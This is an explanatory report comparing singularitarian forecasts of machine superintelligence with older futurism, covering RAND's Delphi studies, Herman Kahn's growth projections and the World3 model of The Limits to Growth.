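# Singularitarian forecasting compared with the older tradition of futurism

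## What is singularitarian forecasting, and what is it compared with?

Singularitarian forecasting is an approach to the long-term future that expects machines to overtake human intelligence, usually within decades, and technology and the economy to change faster after that than ever before. Its best-known figures are the British mathematician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The word "singularity" links them, but it is loose enough that two people can both expect one and disagree about most of the details.

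Singularitarian forecasters joined an older field called futurism, or futures studies, which is the organised attempt, mostly since 1945, to describe possible, probable or desirable futures of whole societies. People speculated about the future long before that, but Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* dates the serious study of it to the years just after the Second World War. Military planners at the time were choosing weapons that would take decades to develop, and they wanted some idea of what an enemy might have by then. The US Air Force created a research organisation called RAND to help, and a good deal of later futurism came out of it.

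This report uses Herman Kahn's books and *The Limits to Growth* to represent the older tradition. Kahn was a RAND strategist who left to found the Hudson Institute and wrote books about the year 2000 and the next two centuries. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, used a computer model of the world called World3. The Club of Rome was an international circle of scientists, businessmen and officials.

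### Predictions, projections and scenarios

A prediction is a claim about what will happen. Before the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, prominent Americans made predictions about the next hundred years, including that "Each well-to-do man will have a telephone in his residence". Anyone can check whether a claim like that turned out to be right.

A conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds. *The Limits to Growth* projected that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged. If those trends change, the projection has not failed, because its condition no longer holds. A critic can refute it only by showing that the trends continued without the predicted result, or that the reasoning from trends to result was bad. Readers tend to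 overlook the condition, and *The Limits to Growth* made it easier to overlook by also calling a sudden and uncontrollable decline the "most probable result".

A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent story of how events might unfold, meant to help with thinking and planning. In the late 1960s, planners at Royal Dutch Shell worked through several scenarios, including one in which the oil supply from the Middle East broke down. According to Rejeski and Olson, this led the company to diversify its sources before the embargo of 1973–74. If there had been no embargo, the scenario would have been less useful, but not false.

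Futurists drew these distinctions themselves but did not always keep to them. In their RAND paper *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" for mapping out possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one. The members of the commission behind *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, likewise said that they wanted to suggest "alternative futures" more than to prophesy. Yet in describing the world of 1984, Gordon and Helmer wrote that "a permanent lunar base will have been established", which reads as a prediction rather than one possibility among several. Anyone who scores the old futurists therefore has to decide, case by case, whether a claim describes a possible future or predicts a single one. This is less of a problem with Kurzweil, who puts the singularity at about 2045 and means it as a prediction.

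### The tools of post-war futurism

Time's *The Futurists* introduced the new profession to the magazine's readers. It called extrapolation the profession's basic tool and described two stranger ones, Kahn's "scenario writing" and RAND's "Delphi" method.

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past figures and extending it into the future. The hard part is choosing the curve. Suppose a quantity was 1 ten years ago and is 2 today. A straight line and a curve of constant percentage growth both fit these figures exactly, but the straight line gives 3 in ten years and 7 in fifty, while the growth curve gives 4 and 64. Gordon and Helmer thought that standard extrapolation was usually fairly reliable for five to ten years ahead, and that beyond this forecasters relied increasingly on judgment, whether they admitted it or not.

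Kahn developed the scenario at RAND while studying the use of hydrogen bombs. There had been no thermonuclear wars to extrapolate from, so he told planners a detailed story in which their own policies played out, to make them face the assumptions behind those policies and their possible consequences. The method doesn't produce probabilities. A member of the group at Shell that adopted it from Kahn called it "planning as learning".

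In a Delphi survey, experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Its inventors kept the experts apart so that oratory, prominent authority and facing a majority in person would not sway their judgment. Although Gordon and Helmer did not claim that this turned opinion into knowledge, they argued that governments were already planning ten to fifty years ahead on somebody's intuition, and that it was better to gather the intuition systematically.

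They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. (Rejeski and Olson give the number as more than 100.) Of the 82, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to RAND. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of between 14 and 15 completed questionnaires per round.

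The science panel shows how the rounds worked. In the first, the experimenters asked for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the replies produced a list of 49. In the second, each expert spread his probability for each item over a series of periods, and the experimenters worked out the year by which he gave the item an even chance of having happened. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. In the third round, they announced the items on which the panel broadly agreed and invited objections. For some of the others, they asked anyone whose date fell well outside the middle of the group to give a reason. In the final round, they presented the minority's reasons and asked for dates again.

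When the panels answered a question more than once, their opinions typically converged, with the gap between the quartiles shrinking to five-eighths of its original width. This agreement did not show that the forecasts were accurate, and the medians could move a long way. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds. Between rounds, the experimenters had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed, and Gordon and Helmer admitted they could not say what had caused the shift.

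They also found that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the wait until the median date. For an event that the median expert put in 2000, 36 years off, the quartiles would fall at about 1988 and 2024, with half of the answers outside that range. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper on the method, gives one fair test of such a study, which is whether it lets a planner tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. On that test, the wide ranges were at least as useful as the medians.

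Experts did not always improve on trend extrapolation either. The population panel expected slower growth than past trends implied, with about 8 billion people by 2100. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a retrospective for RAND, Bauman noted that the world had reached 7.8 billion about 80 years ahead of that forecast. The panel was right to doubt that the past trend would continue unchanged, but it overestimated the slowdown.

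The experimenters originally asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then replaced this with a narrower question, about a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer printed questions in English. The median answer became 1995, and then 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The panel therefore reached its consensus on intelligent machines partly because it was no longer considering the larger question.

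The high-IQ machine is number 18 in the published list of 25 developments, between the use of computers in tax collection and a universal language. When Gordon and Helmer discussed automation's effects on society, they wrote about unemployment and about protecting some services from robots. They did not ask how such a machine might change the dates of the other 24 developments, which is the question a singularitarian would start with.

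### Three meanings of "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" and observed that most of them fall into three groups. Yudkowsky had sorted them the same way in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found.

Kurzweil's singularity is the culmination of a steady acceleration in technological change. People use technology to make better technology, so change speeds up, and what anyone has seen in one lifetime is a poor guide to the next. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

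Vinge's singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans exist and people can no longer foresee what happens, because a person would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play at its level. Vinge's argument limits what forecasters can say about the world after such minds exist, but they can still guess when those minds will arrive.

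Good's central idea was a feedback loop. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, he pointed out, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Current researchers have built most on this sense. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve for the loop to run: software alone, software and chip technology, or chip production as well.

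The three ideas support one another in their mild versions, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Kurzweil's exponential curves for computing power to describe the year 2099, well past the date at which he expects machines to outthink people. This contradicts Vinge, because it describes what lies beyond the horizon. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's idea, because machines that redesign themselves at machine speed would leave the old curve behind. Yudkowsky himself defended the explosion but saw no need for it to follow a smooth exponential path. Someone can also believe in the explosion and doubt the horizon. A spectator who cannot foresee a single move by Deep Blue can still foresee that it will win.

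The idea of acceleration is not by itself unique to singularitarians. Yudkowsky listed Alvin Toffler, with a question mark, among its advocates, and Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was one of the most popular books of the older futurism.

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Sandberg quoted a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam's version already combined acceleration with the end of human affairs as people knew them. Readers who know some mathematics have mistakenly taken the word to mean a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. According to Sandberg, few if any people think infinite progress plausible.

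### Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean a person who believes in the idea of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a group that wanted to use technology to remake the human body and mind. The word later came to mean an activist, a "friend of the Singularity" who works to bring it about. Yudkowsky set out the beliefs behind that sense in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which described the singularity as a secular event that was possible and beneficial, and that its adherents worked towards. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the term more loosely, for someone who understood the singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life.

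The creed of 2000 was optimistic. Yudkowsky, who wrote it, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that same year in the hope of hastening superhuman intelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence with it, and he turned to the problem of making such a machine friendly. Vinge had already suggested in 1993 that the singularity might threaten human existence. If the definition of a singularitarian required optimism, it would be hard to say whether Yudkowsky himself qualified. Singularitarians share a belief about how fast and how large the change will be, but they disagree about whether it will be good.

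A technophile forecaster expects radical and mostly beneficial technological change, with or without an intelligence explosion. The term therefore includes forecasters whose predictions did not depend on a self-improving machine, such as Kahn, with his scenarios of rapid worldwide economic growth, and an expert of 1964 who looked forward to fusion power in the 1980s and mines on the Moon. But it excludes singularitarians who expect the explosion to end in disaster.

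| | Date | Question asked | Method | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Kahn | Main books 1967 and 1976 | Where will present trends take the world over decades and centuries? | Extrapolation of long trends, with scenarios | Continued growth and a far richer world |
| *The Limits to Growth* | 1972 | What happens if population and industry keep growing on a finite planet? | Computer simulation | Limits within a century, then a sudden decline, unless the trends change |
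| Singularitarians | Good's argument 1965; the name 1991 | When will machines surpass human intelligence, and how fast will change be then? | Extrapolation of computing trends; arguments about self-improvement | Faster change than ever before, for good or ill |

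## How did Herman Kahn forecast the next 200 years?

Herman Kahn took centuries-old trends, assumed they would continue, and then asked when and why each would bend. He first did this on a large scale in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with the sociologist Anthony Wiener. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), he and two colleagues, the physicist William Brown and the political scientist Leon Martel, extended the forecast from thirty-three years to two centuries. All of them worked at the Hudson Institute, whose clients, according to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, included the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission.

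### The multifold trend and the surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener summarised their method in an essay for *Toward the Year 2000*. They began with thirteen trends in Western society, which they called the "multifold trend". Some were material, such as industrialisation, rising affluence, population growth and a growing capacity for mass destruction. Others concerned knowledge, including the rise of permanent institutions for research and innovation. Values were also becoming more worldly, practical and pleasure-seeking. Kahn and Wiener thought that most of these trends went back hundreds of years and would very likely last until 2000, though some might level off after that.

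Kahn and Wiener divided the twentieth century into thirds and listed the main events of each. A forecaster who extended the trends of 1900 would have missed the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression. One who did the same in 1933 would have missed the Second World War and the end of the European empires. They conceded that probably nobody would have predicted most of these events.

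Kahn and Wiener used the surprise-free projection, which continues present trends and theories without unexpected breaks. It goes a little beyond extending past figures. Simply continuing population growth gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they projected 6.4 billion because they also considered what people then knew and expected about birth rates. (The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion.) For the United States, they gave a range. Income per head was about $3,560 in 1965 and might be less than $5,000 or more than $15,000 by 2000, equivalent to annual growth of about 1 per cent or 4 per cent. Their best estimate of total output was close to the top of its range.

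The name is misleading in one respect, because Kahn and Wiener did expect surprises. They wrote that it would be very surprising if any period of thirty-three years produced none. But they had no way of choosing among thousands of possible wars, depressions and revolutions, so they left them all out. They called the result the "Standard World" and thought it less improbable than any other single story. They compared it with eight variations, in which nations variously cooperated more closely, turned inward or fell into disorder.

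They also listed 100 technical innovations that they thought likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a later panel judged about 45 per cent of these forecasts accurate.

Unlike many futurists, Kahn did not look down on extrapolation. An account of his approach from the Hudson Institute defends it on the grounds that journalists using simple extrapolation had often made better forecasts than skilled scientists and engineers. Experts who cannot see how anyone will make the next improvement find it hard to believe that someone will, a difficulty that people who look only at the trend don't have.

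But an extrapolation depends heavily on the baseline chosen. The same account imagines a country that has grown at 2 per cent a year for a long time and at 6 per cent for the past decade. After thirty more years, the lower rate would make its economy 1.8 times as large and the higher rate 5.7 times. To choose between the rates, the forecaster has to decide what caused the faster growth and whether that cause will last.

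### The Great Transition

In *The Next 200 Years*, Kahn forecast a third watershed in human history, after the agricultural revolution of about 8000 BC and the industrial revolution of about 1800. It would be the arrival of a "postindustrial" society, in which most people provide services and few grow food or make things. He called the world's passage from poverty to wealth the Great Transition and expected it to take 400 years, from 1776 to 2176, with the American bicentennial at the midpoint.

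Kahn had worked out the shape of the curves two years earlier, in *Hudson Standard World #1* (Kahn and Martel, 1974). Kahn and Martel noted that world population was growing at about 2 per cent a year and world product, the total output of all countries, at about 5 per cent. They expected both rates to peak between about 1975 and 1985 and then fall for a century or two. They thought this turning point was so important that historians might one day date everything as before or after it.

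The table compares the 1976 book's forecast for 2176 with rounded starting figures. Money is in mid-1970s dollars, except for the 1776 figure of $200 a head, which is Kahn and Wiener's rough ceiling for any large society before industrialisation. The growth rates are the constant annual rates needed to get from the mid-1970s figures to the 2176 forecast.

| | 1776 | Mid-1970s | 2176 | Range for 2176 | Implied growth per year |
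|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | under 1 billion | about 4 billion | 15 billion | 7.5 to 30 billion | 0.7% (0.3% to 1.0%) |
| World product | under $0.2 trillion | about $5 trillion | $300 trillion | $60 to $1,500 trillion | 2.1% (1.2% to 2.9%) |
| Income per head | about $200 | about $1,250 | $20,000 | $7,000 to $60,000 | 1.4% (0.9% to 1.9%) |

Kahn's highest figure for world product is 25 times his lowest, although the growth rates behind them differ by less than two percentage points. Small differences in growth compound over 200 years, so even a forecaster who knew the average rate to within one percentage point either way could not have given a narrower range.

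Income per head had grown by about 0.9 per cent a year over the previous two centuries. Kahn expected it to grow faster on average over the next two, but unevenly. He and Martel forecast about $3,000 a head in 2000, which required growth of 3.4 per cent a year from 1974. For the end of the twenty-first century they gave a range of $5,000 to $25,000 and thought the lower end more likely. Reaching $5,000 would require growth of only 0.5 per cent a year after 2000.

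Kahn later lowered the forecast in *Introduction to World Economic Development*. He expected population to level off at two or three times its size at the time, and world product at perhaps twenty or thirty times. In 1976 he had forecast nearly four times and about sixty times. The change made the average person roughly ten times as rich, down from sixteen. He repeated the 1976 book's central claim, that people would be "numerous, rich, and in control of the forces of nature", and called it a prediction, on condition that the world avoided bad luck and bad management.

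Kahn was now presenting the curves as a forecast he believed, which is much firmer language than he had used a few years earlier. In 1974, he and Martel had described the same curves as a device for exploring trends and bringing out disagreements, and had asked readers not to take them as a prediction.

### Why growth would slow

*The Limits to Growth*, whose computer model the next section describes, had projected that growth would end in shortages, pollution and collapse. Kahn agreed that growth would end, but he thought people would lose interest in it long before the earth ran out of anything essential.

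Kahn estimated that the planet could support ten times the population of the 1970s and one or two hundred times the output. He forecast that growth would stop well short of both because of "social limits", by which he meant changes in what people want and how they live as they become richer.

Kahn argued that people choose to have fewer children as they move to cities, learn to read, earn more and get access to better birth control. This had already happened in the rich countries, and he expected the poor ones to follow as they developed. He concluded that the quickest way to slow population growth was to make poor countries richer.

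In the Hudson Institute's account, Kahn's argument about income was that billions of people would "eventually decide not to work so hard to increase their income". Kahn and Wiener had already described such a society in 1967. In their postindustrial world, nobody's income would fall below a certain floor, efficiency would matter less, and people would value work and achievement less. Kahn and Wiener wondered whether people would return to older ideas of the good life or spend their time searching for meaning.

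Kahn and Martel concluded that faster growth in the present would bring the slowdown sooner, because richer families have fewer children and a smaller population produces less in total. They also thought that a rich world would cope better with trouble, such as a run of bad weather that ruined harvests.

Kahn had better evidence that population growth would slow than that economic growth would. Demographers had watched birth rates fall in one industrial country after another, so he was extending an observed pattern. No country, however, had yet become so rich that its people stopped wanting more. Economic growth in the rich countries did slow after 1973, but this doesn't show that their people wanted less, since weaker productivity growth would produce much the same figures.

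Kahn also had an unflattering explanation for why the opposite view was popular. In an interview quoted in Reason's *Doomsday Criers & Technocrats*, he pointed out that a moderate-income family in Portugal could afford servants and live better than a much richer American family. When everyone gets richer, servants become expensive and quiet places become crowded. He thought the upper classes noticed what they were losing and mistook it for a global crisis. This may explain why some people disliked growth, but it doesn't show whether the planet could sustain it.

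### How the argument worked for energy

Kahn wrote *The Next 200 Years* soon after the oil embargo of 1973–74, when many people saw the queues for petrol as proof that growth had reached its limits. He treated the shortage as a pricing problem. He told an interviewer that natural gas was the most convenient fuel available, but Americans had priced it at twenty cents per thousand cubic feet when it should have sold for a dollar, so everybody burned it in preference to coal or oil.

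Kahn and Martel made a similar point about Middle Eastern oil. It was cheap to produce, but they argued that other sources cost less once buyers counted the full cost of depending on the region. Buyers had relied on the region because they believed its advantage would last.

Kahn argued that if energy prices rose to the true cost, people would use less energy and companies would develop alternatives. Coal could supply energy to the United States for many decades while engineers developed solar, geothermal and fusion power, none of which would run out on any timescale that mattered. He concluded that energy could make growth more expensive for a while but could not end it.

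Kahn argued the same way about pollution. He and Martel estimated that a city could hardly cut its number of cars by more than a factor of two or three, whereas a better engine might cut the pollution from each car by a factor of 10 to 100. They expected new technology to cause new problems, and further technology and money to solve most of them. But they added that some problems call for a change in attitudes, and that others are conditions people have to live with.

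The economist Lincoln Gordon reviewed Kahn's argument for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. In *Limits to the Growth Debate*, Gordon (1976) agreed entirely with Kahn about minerals and accepted that somebody would develop the existing alternatives to oil and gas. But he found that some of Kahn's cost estimates were already out of date, and that these were always too low. He also thought Kahn had probably exaggerated how soon solar electricity would compete. He warned that if solar power cost several times as much as oil, it could hold back poorer countries considerably. Solar electricity became cheap only in the 2010s, so Gordon was right to worry about the wait.

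### The four positions

In their first chapter, Kahn and his co-authors sorted opinions about growth into four positions. A convinced neo-Malthusian believes the earth's resources are a fixed stock, so growth uses them up and brings disaster closer. (The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun the food supply.) A guarded pessimist is less certain but thinks it safer to slow down than to count on new technology. A guarded optimist expects technology and reasonable management to make the whole world prosperous but thinks serious accidents are possible. A technology-and-growth enthusiast believes people can overcome any limit.

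Kahn's own argument best fits the guarded optimist, though it leans somewhat towards the enthusiast on subjects such as energy. Reviewing the book for the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the political scientist Baldwin called its tone qualified optimism and noted that Kahn and his co-authors preferred the word "realism". He also pointed to their warnings about irreversible damage to the environment. They had written that the more one studies the environment, the more one senses its "fragility". Time used only two camps, Malthusians and Cornucopians, and put everyone at the Hudson Institute among the Cornucopians.

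A forecaster can be optimistic about technology without expecting ever faster change. Kahn thought that technology could remove nearly every physical obstacle to growth, but he still forecast that growth would slow. According to the profile *Herman Kahn*, he wanted people to commit themselves to technology again, because he thought that it could not cure everything but that they could not do without it.

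Kahn left space out of his main projection, although settling it was the obvious way for growth to continue beyond the earth. He and Wiener had included permanent Moon bases and interplanetary travel among their 100 likely innovations, and he later hoped that factories in orbit would grow very large crystals. Kahn and Martel remarked that a great expansion into space, perhaps 200 years away, would add another S-shaped curve to the one they had drawn, as settlers started a new round of growth that would presumably level off too.

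### Computers that match human abilities

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener thought it likely that by the end of the century computers would match or surpass some of the most distinctively human intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. They added that finding computers incapable of this would be one of the most important discoveries of the century. They were writing during the early peak of enthusiasm about artificial intelligence, which Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* dates to 1956–1973.

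This made no difference to the growth curve, though a reader who knows the argument I. J. Good had published two years earlier might expect it to change the whole forecast. There are two likely reasons the curve stayed the same.

Kahn's extrapolations already included innovation. Steam engines, electricity and the motor car had all been part of the long trend of economic growth, and Kahn assumed that the trend would need inventions of similar importance just to continue. He treated computers as another source of such inventions. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations includes the computer as a "general intellectual collaborator" in entry 76, just before cheap transuranic elements. The entry gives design as one of ten uses. Like Gordon and Helmer in 1964, Kahn and Wiener did not consider there how such a machine might affect the rest of their list.

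The other reason is that a thinking machine would help people produce more, but Kahn expected social limits, rather than production, to hold growth back. He and Wiener took widespread automation for granted in their postindustrial society, where they also expected people to care less about efficiency. If people stop striving once they are rich enough, better machines make them rich sooner and growth slows earlier. This reasoning would fail if some demand for growth didn't depend on what ordinary consumers wanted, or if machines improved whether or not anyone wanted them to.

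### The forecast after fifty years

Kahn's range for population has held up, but his central figure now looks too high. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put world population at 8.2 billion and expected it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. That peak is within Kahn's range of 7.5 to 30 billion but almost a third below his central figure of 15 billion. When Kahn and Martel wrote in 1974, UN studies suggested an eventual population of 10 to 16 billion. Kahn and Martel raised the upper limit to 30 billion, but the UN's projected peak is now close to the lower limit of those earlier studies. They also dated the peak in the population growth rate too late, since it had already occurred in the 1960s.

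His forecast for income is harder to judge. According to World Bank figures, world output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since the mid-1970s and income per head by about 1.5 per cent, which is close to the 1.4 per cent that would lead to $20,000 in 2176. But Kahn expected the fastest growth to come first. He and Martel had world product reaching $10 trillion in 1985 and $15 to $20 trillion in 2000. It only about doubled between 1974 and 2000, so it took until about 2000 to reach the level they had expected for 1985. If growth now slows as Kahn thought it would, the world will fall short of his central figure.

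Gordon thought the only certain thing about economic projections over one or two centuries was that they would be wrong, because so much depended on discoveries that nobody had made yet. It amused him that Kahn's curves turned at exactly the date of the American bicentennial. He also complained that Kahn hedged so thoroughly that, whatever happened, he could point to a sentence that had anticipated it. The wide ranges in the table partly support this complaint, since a forecast of anything between $60 trillion and $1,500 trillion is difficult to refute.

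Like Kahn, however, Gordon expected an S-shaped curve, and he thought that attitudes to income would change radically somewhere between $2,000 and $42,000 a head. He disagreed with Kahn mainly about the poorest countries. Kahn and Martel had calculated that if income per head in India grew by just 2.3 per cent a year, it would rise tenfold in a century and a hundredfold in two. Gordon compared this to the reasoning of Pangloss, the foolish optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. He thought South Asia was more likely to remain poor unless birth rates fell quickly, and he feared that tropical Africa might be even worse off.

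India has done better than either man's figures suggested. Its income per head has grown by more than 3 per cent a year since the mid-1970s, and its birth rate has fallen to about two children per woman. Gordon's warning has been more accurate for sub-Saharan Africa, where the UN expects much of the remaining growth in world population. A single curve for the whole world hides this difference, and Gordon criticised *The Limits to Growth* for the same fault.

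Time reported a more practical objection from Adam Yarmolinsky, a professor at the University of Massachusetts. He asked how the world was supposed to reach the future Kahn described, and whether people were more likely to succeed by focusing on a target centuries away or by watching for the obstacles immediately in front of them. Kahn did expect trouble in the near term, including a growing risk of serious war. But a surprise-free projection leaves out wars and depressions by design, so it could not help readers estimate how likely the world was to reach that future.

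## How did The Limits to Growth model the future?

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) argued that physical limits would stop growth, probably through a collapse, unless people stopped it first. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it as members of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied the question for the Club of Rome. Herman Kahn, by contrast, thought that people would lose interest in growth before they reached any physical limit.

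*The Limits to Growth* used system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester, a professor of management at MIT, had developed for studying companies and then cities. In 1970, Forrester showed the Club of Rome a first model of the whole world, later known as World2. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), he concluded from such models that government programmes often produce ineffective or harmful results that nobody intended. The Meadows team then built a larger model, World3. The two models are easy to confuse, and some of the best-known criticisms of *The Limits to Growth* were actually about World2.

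### Five quantities and the loops between them

World3 has five main quantities: population, industrial capital (such as factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. It leaves out national borders, trade and politics, treats all minerals and fuels as one resource, and includes only long-lived pollutants that spread around the globe. A computer starts with values for 1900 and calculates, step by step, how the quantities affect one another until 2100.

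The quantities affect one another through feedback loops, which are chains of cause and effect that lead back to where they started. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, some of the goods that factories produce are new machines, which add to the stock of capital and let the factories produce more the next year, including more machines. As long as investment stays well ahead of wear and tear, capital grows exponentially.

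A balancing loop works against a change. If population grows and the food supply doesn't, there is less food for each person. Poorer nutrition raises the death rate, and population falls until there is enough food for each person again. Meadows and colleagues compared this kind of loop to a thermostat.

The balancing loops act late. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take up to twenty years to make people ill. Population and industry can therefore grow past the level the earth can support before anything stops them, which the team called "overshoot". People may also erode soil or exhaust resources during the overshoot, which leaves the earth able to support fewer people afterwards. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded while a passenger gives directions, where the driver always reacts late and can only stay safe by slowing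 down.

The modellers had good data for some of these links and almost none for others. For example, they had to guess the shape of the curve relating pollution to life expectancy. They assumed that ten times the pollution of 1970 would make almost no difference and that a hundred times would make a large one. When they tried other curves, the model behaved much the same way, and they concluded that the structure of the loops mattered more than the exact numbers. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of bad data, but it means the results depend heavily on having the right loops. A columnist who went through the model's 150 equations for "Computation and the Human Predicament", in *American Scientist*, reported that doing so had not increased his confidence in its predictive power.

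### What stops growth in each run

For the "standard run", Meadows and colleagues assumed that people would go on behaving as they had since 1900, and that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Population and industry grow exponentially, and industry uses up the best deposits first. It must then put more of its capital into mining and less into new factories. Eventually investment is too low to replace the machines that wear out, and industrial output falls. Farms get less fertiliser and fuel, and hospitals get fewer supplies. Population keeps rising for a while, because there are so many young people, and then falls as the death rate climbs.

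A supply that would last 250 years at the present rate of use lasts about 60 years if use rises by 4 per cent a year. Doubling the supply adds only about 16 years.

The run with doubled resources also ends in collapse, this time because of pollution. Industry grows larger than in the standard run and releases pollution faster than the environment can absorb it. The pollution then cuts food production and raises the death rate.

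The team went on to add technologies, mostly starting in 1975, to see whether any combination would prevent the collapse.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled, and use of new resources per unit of output cut to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
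| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution, because industry grows so much |
| Resource and pollution measures as above, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these measures together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution |

With all the measures in place, average world income nearly reaches the American level of around 1970, but growth still ends before 2100. In each run, removing one limit lets growth continue until it reaches another.

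The model avoided collapse only when the team also limited growth. In the first stabilised run, they set births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to depreciation from 1990. They kept the improvements in recycling and pollution control, made machines last longer, and moved spending from material goods to food, education and health. In this run, population settles slightly above its early-1970s level, and average lifespan is nearly 70 years. Average income is about $1,800 a year, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.

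Technology was essential to this result. When the team held population and capital constant without new technology, resource shortages still eventually reduced output. *The Limits to Growth* called recycling, pollution control and contraception "absolutely vital" if people also limited growth.

Because *The Limits to Growth* did not suggest that governments could simply order births to equal deaths, it includes a more realistic version in which every couple has access to perfect birth control and wants two children on average. Population grows further before it levels off, and people are poorer than in the first version, though still better off than the world average in 1970. If the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, they come too late to keep food and resources from running short before 2100.

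### Was it a prediction?

Meadows and colleagues insisted that none of the runs was a prediction. They compared their aim to saying that a ball thrown into the air will slow down, turn and fall, without saying how high it will go or where it will land. They left the vertical scales off their graphs for this reason, and they called the exact timing "not meaningful".

The Limits to Growth team also trusted the model only up to the point in each run where growth ends. People would surely change their behaviour once population and income began to fall, and the team had not tried to model how. They had the least confidence in the collapse, which is the best-known part of the graphs.

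The Limits to Growth expressed much more confidence that growth would end, stating that without major changes in the present system, it "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The claim is conditional, but its certainty and deadline help explain why many readers treated the book as a prophecy. Two years later, Time reported that the book had predicted that, unless growth stopped, most people would suffocate in pollution or starve soon after 2000. The magazine kept the condition but moved the disaster forward by decades. According to Resilience, a website about sustainability, industrial output in the standard run turns down in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

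Even admirers of the book can find it hard not to treat its results as predictions. The environmental scientist Johan Rockström, whom eoinaldo quotes in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, praised Dennis Meadows for always emphasising that his team had made no predictions. Rockström then added that "we still follow a pathway to disaster".

### Technology as a setting

World3 has no variable for technology as a whole. Meadows and colleagues explained that contraceptive pills, high-yield grain and offshore oil rigs affect such different parts of the world that no single quantity could represent them. They entered each technology separately, usually by changing a number in the simulated year 1975 and keeping the new value from then on. Farming was a partial exception, since crop yields in World3 rise with investment up to a ceiling.

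This choice affects the results a good deal. Suppose again that the world has a 250-year supply of resources at the current rate of use and that industrial output grows by 4 per cent a year. If engineers make a one-time cut of three quarters in the resources needed per unit of output, the supply lasts about 93 years instead of 60. If they instead cut the amount needed by 5 per cent every year, total use falls by about 1 per cent a year and the supply never runs out. While growth continues, a one-time improvement of any size can only delay exhaustion, but steady improvement that outpaces growth can prevent it.

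Robert Boyd, then at the University of California, Davis, tested this in a note in *Science* in 1972, using Forrester's model. He added technology as a quantity that grows over time, which increases the food supply, reduces pollution and reduces the resources industry needs. He also let birth rates fall as people became richer. With these assumptions, which he thought a technological optimist would accept, there was no collapse, and living standards rose to a high level. Boyd concluded that the model could not settle the argument between optimists and pessimists, because its results depended on which side's assumptions were used.

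The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex reached a similar conclusion about World3 itself in *Models of doom* (Cole, 1973). When the researchers let the supply of resources and the control of pollution improve by a per cent or two every year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. One of them, the economist Christopher Freeman, called the original study "Malthus with a computer". He objected that technology had improved continuously for two centuries, but the MIT team had left this improvement out of the parts of the model where it mattered most.

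Cole and his colleagues printed the MIT team's reply in the same book. The team objected that the Sussex researchers had assumed exponential improvement without limits, costs or delays, and so had assumed away what World3 was designed to study. They also thought the disagreement came partly from different views of humanity's place in nature, which no experiment with a model could resolve.

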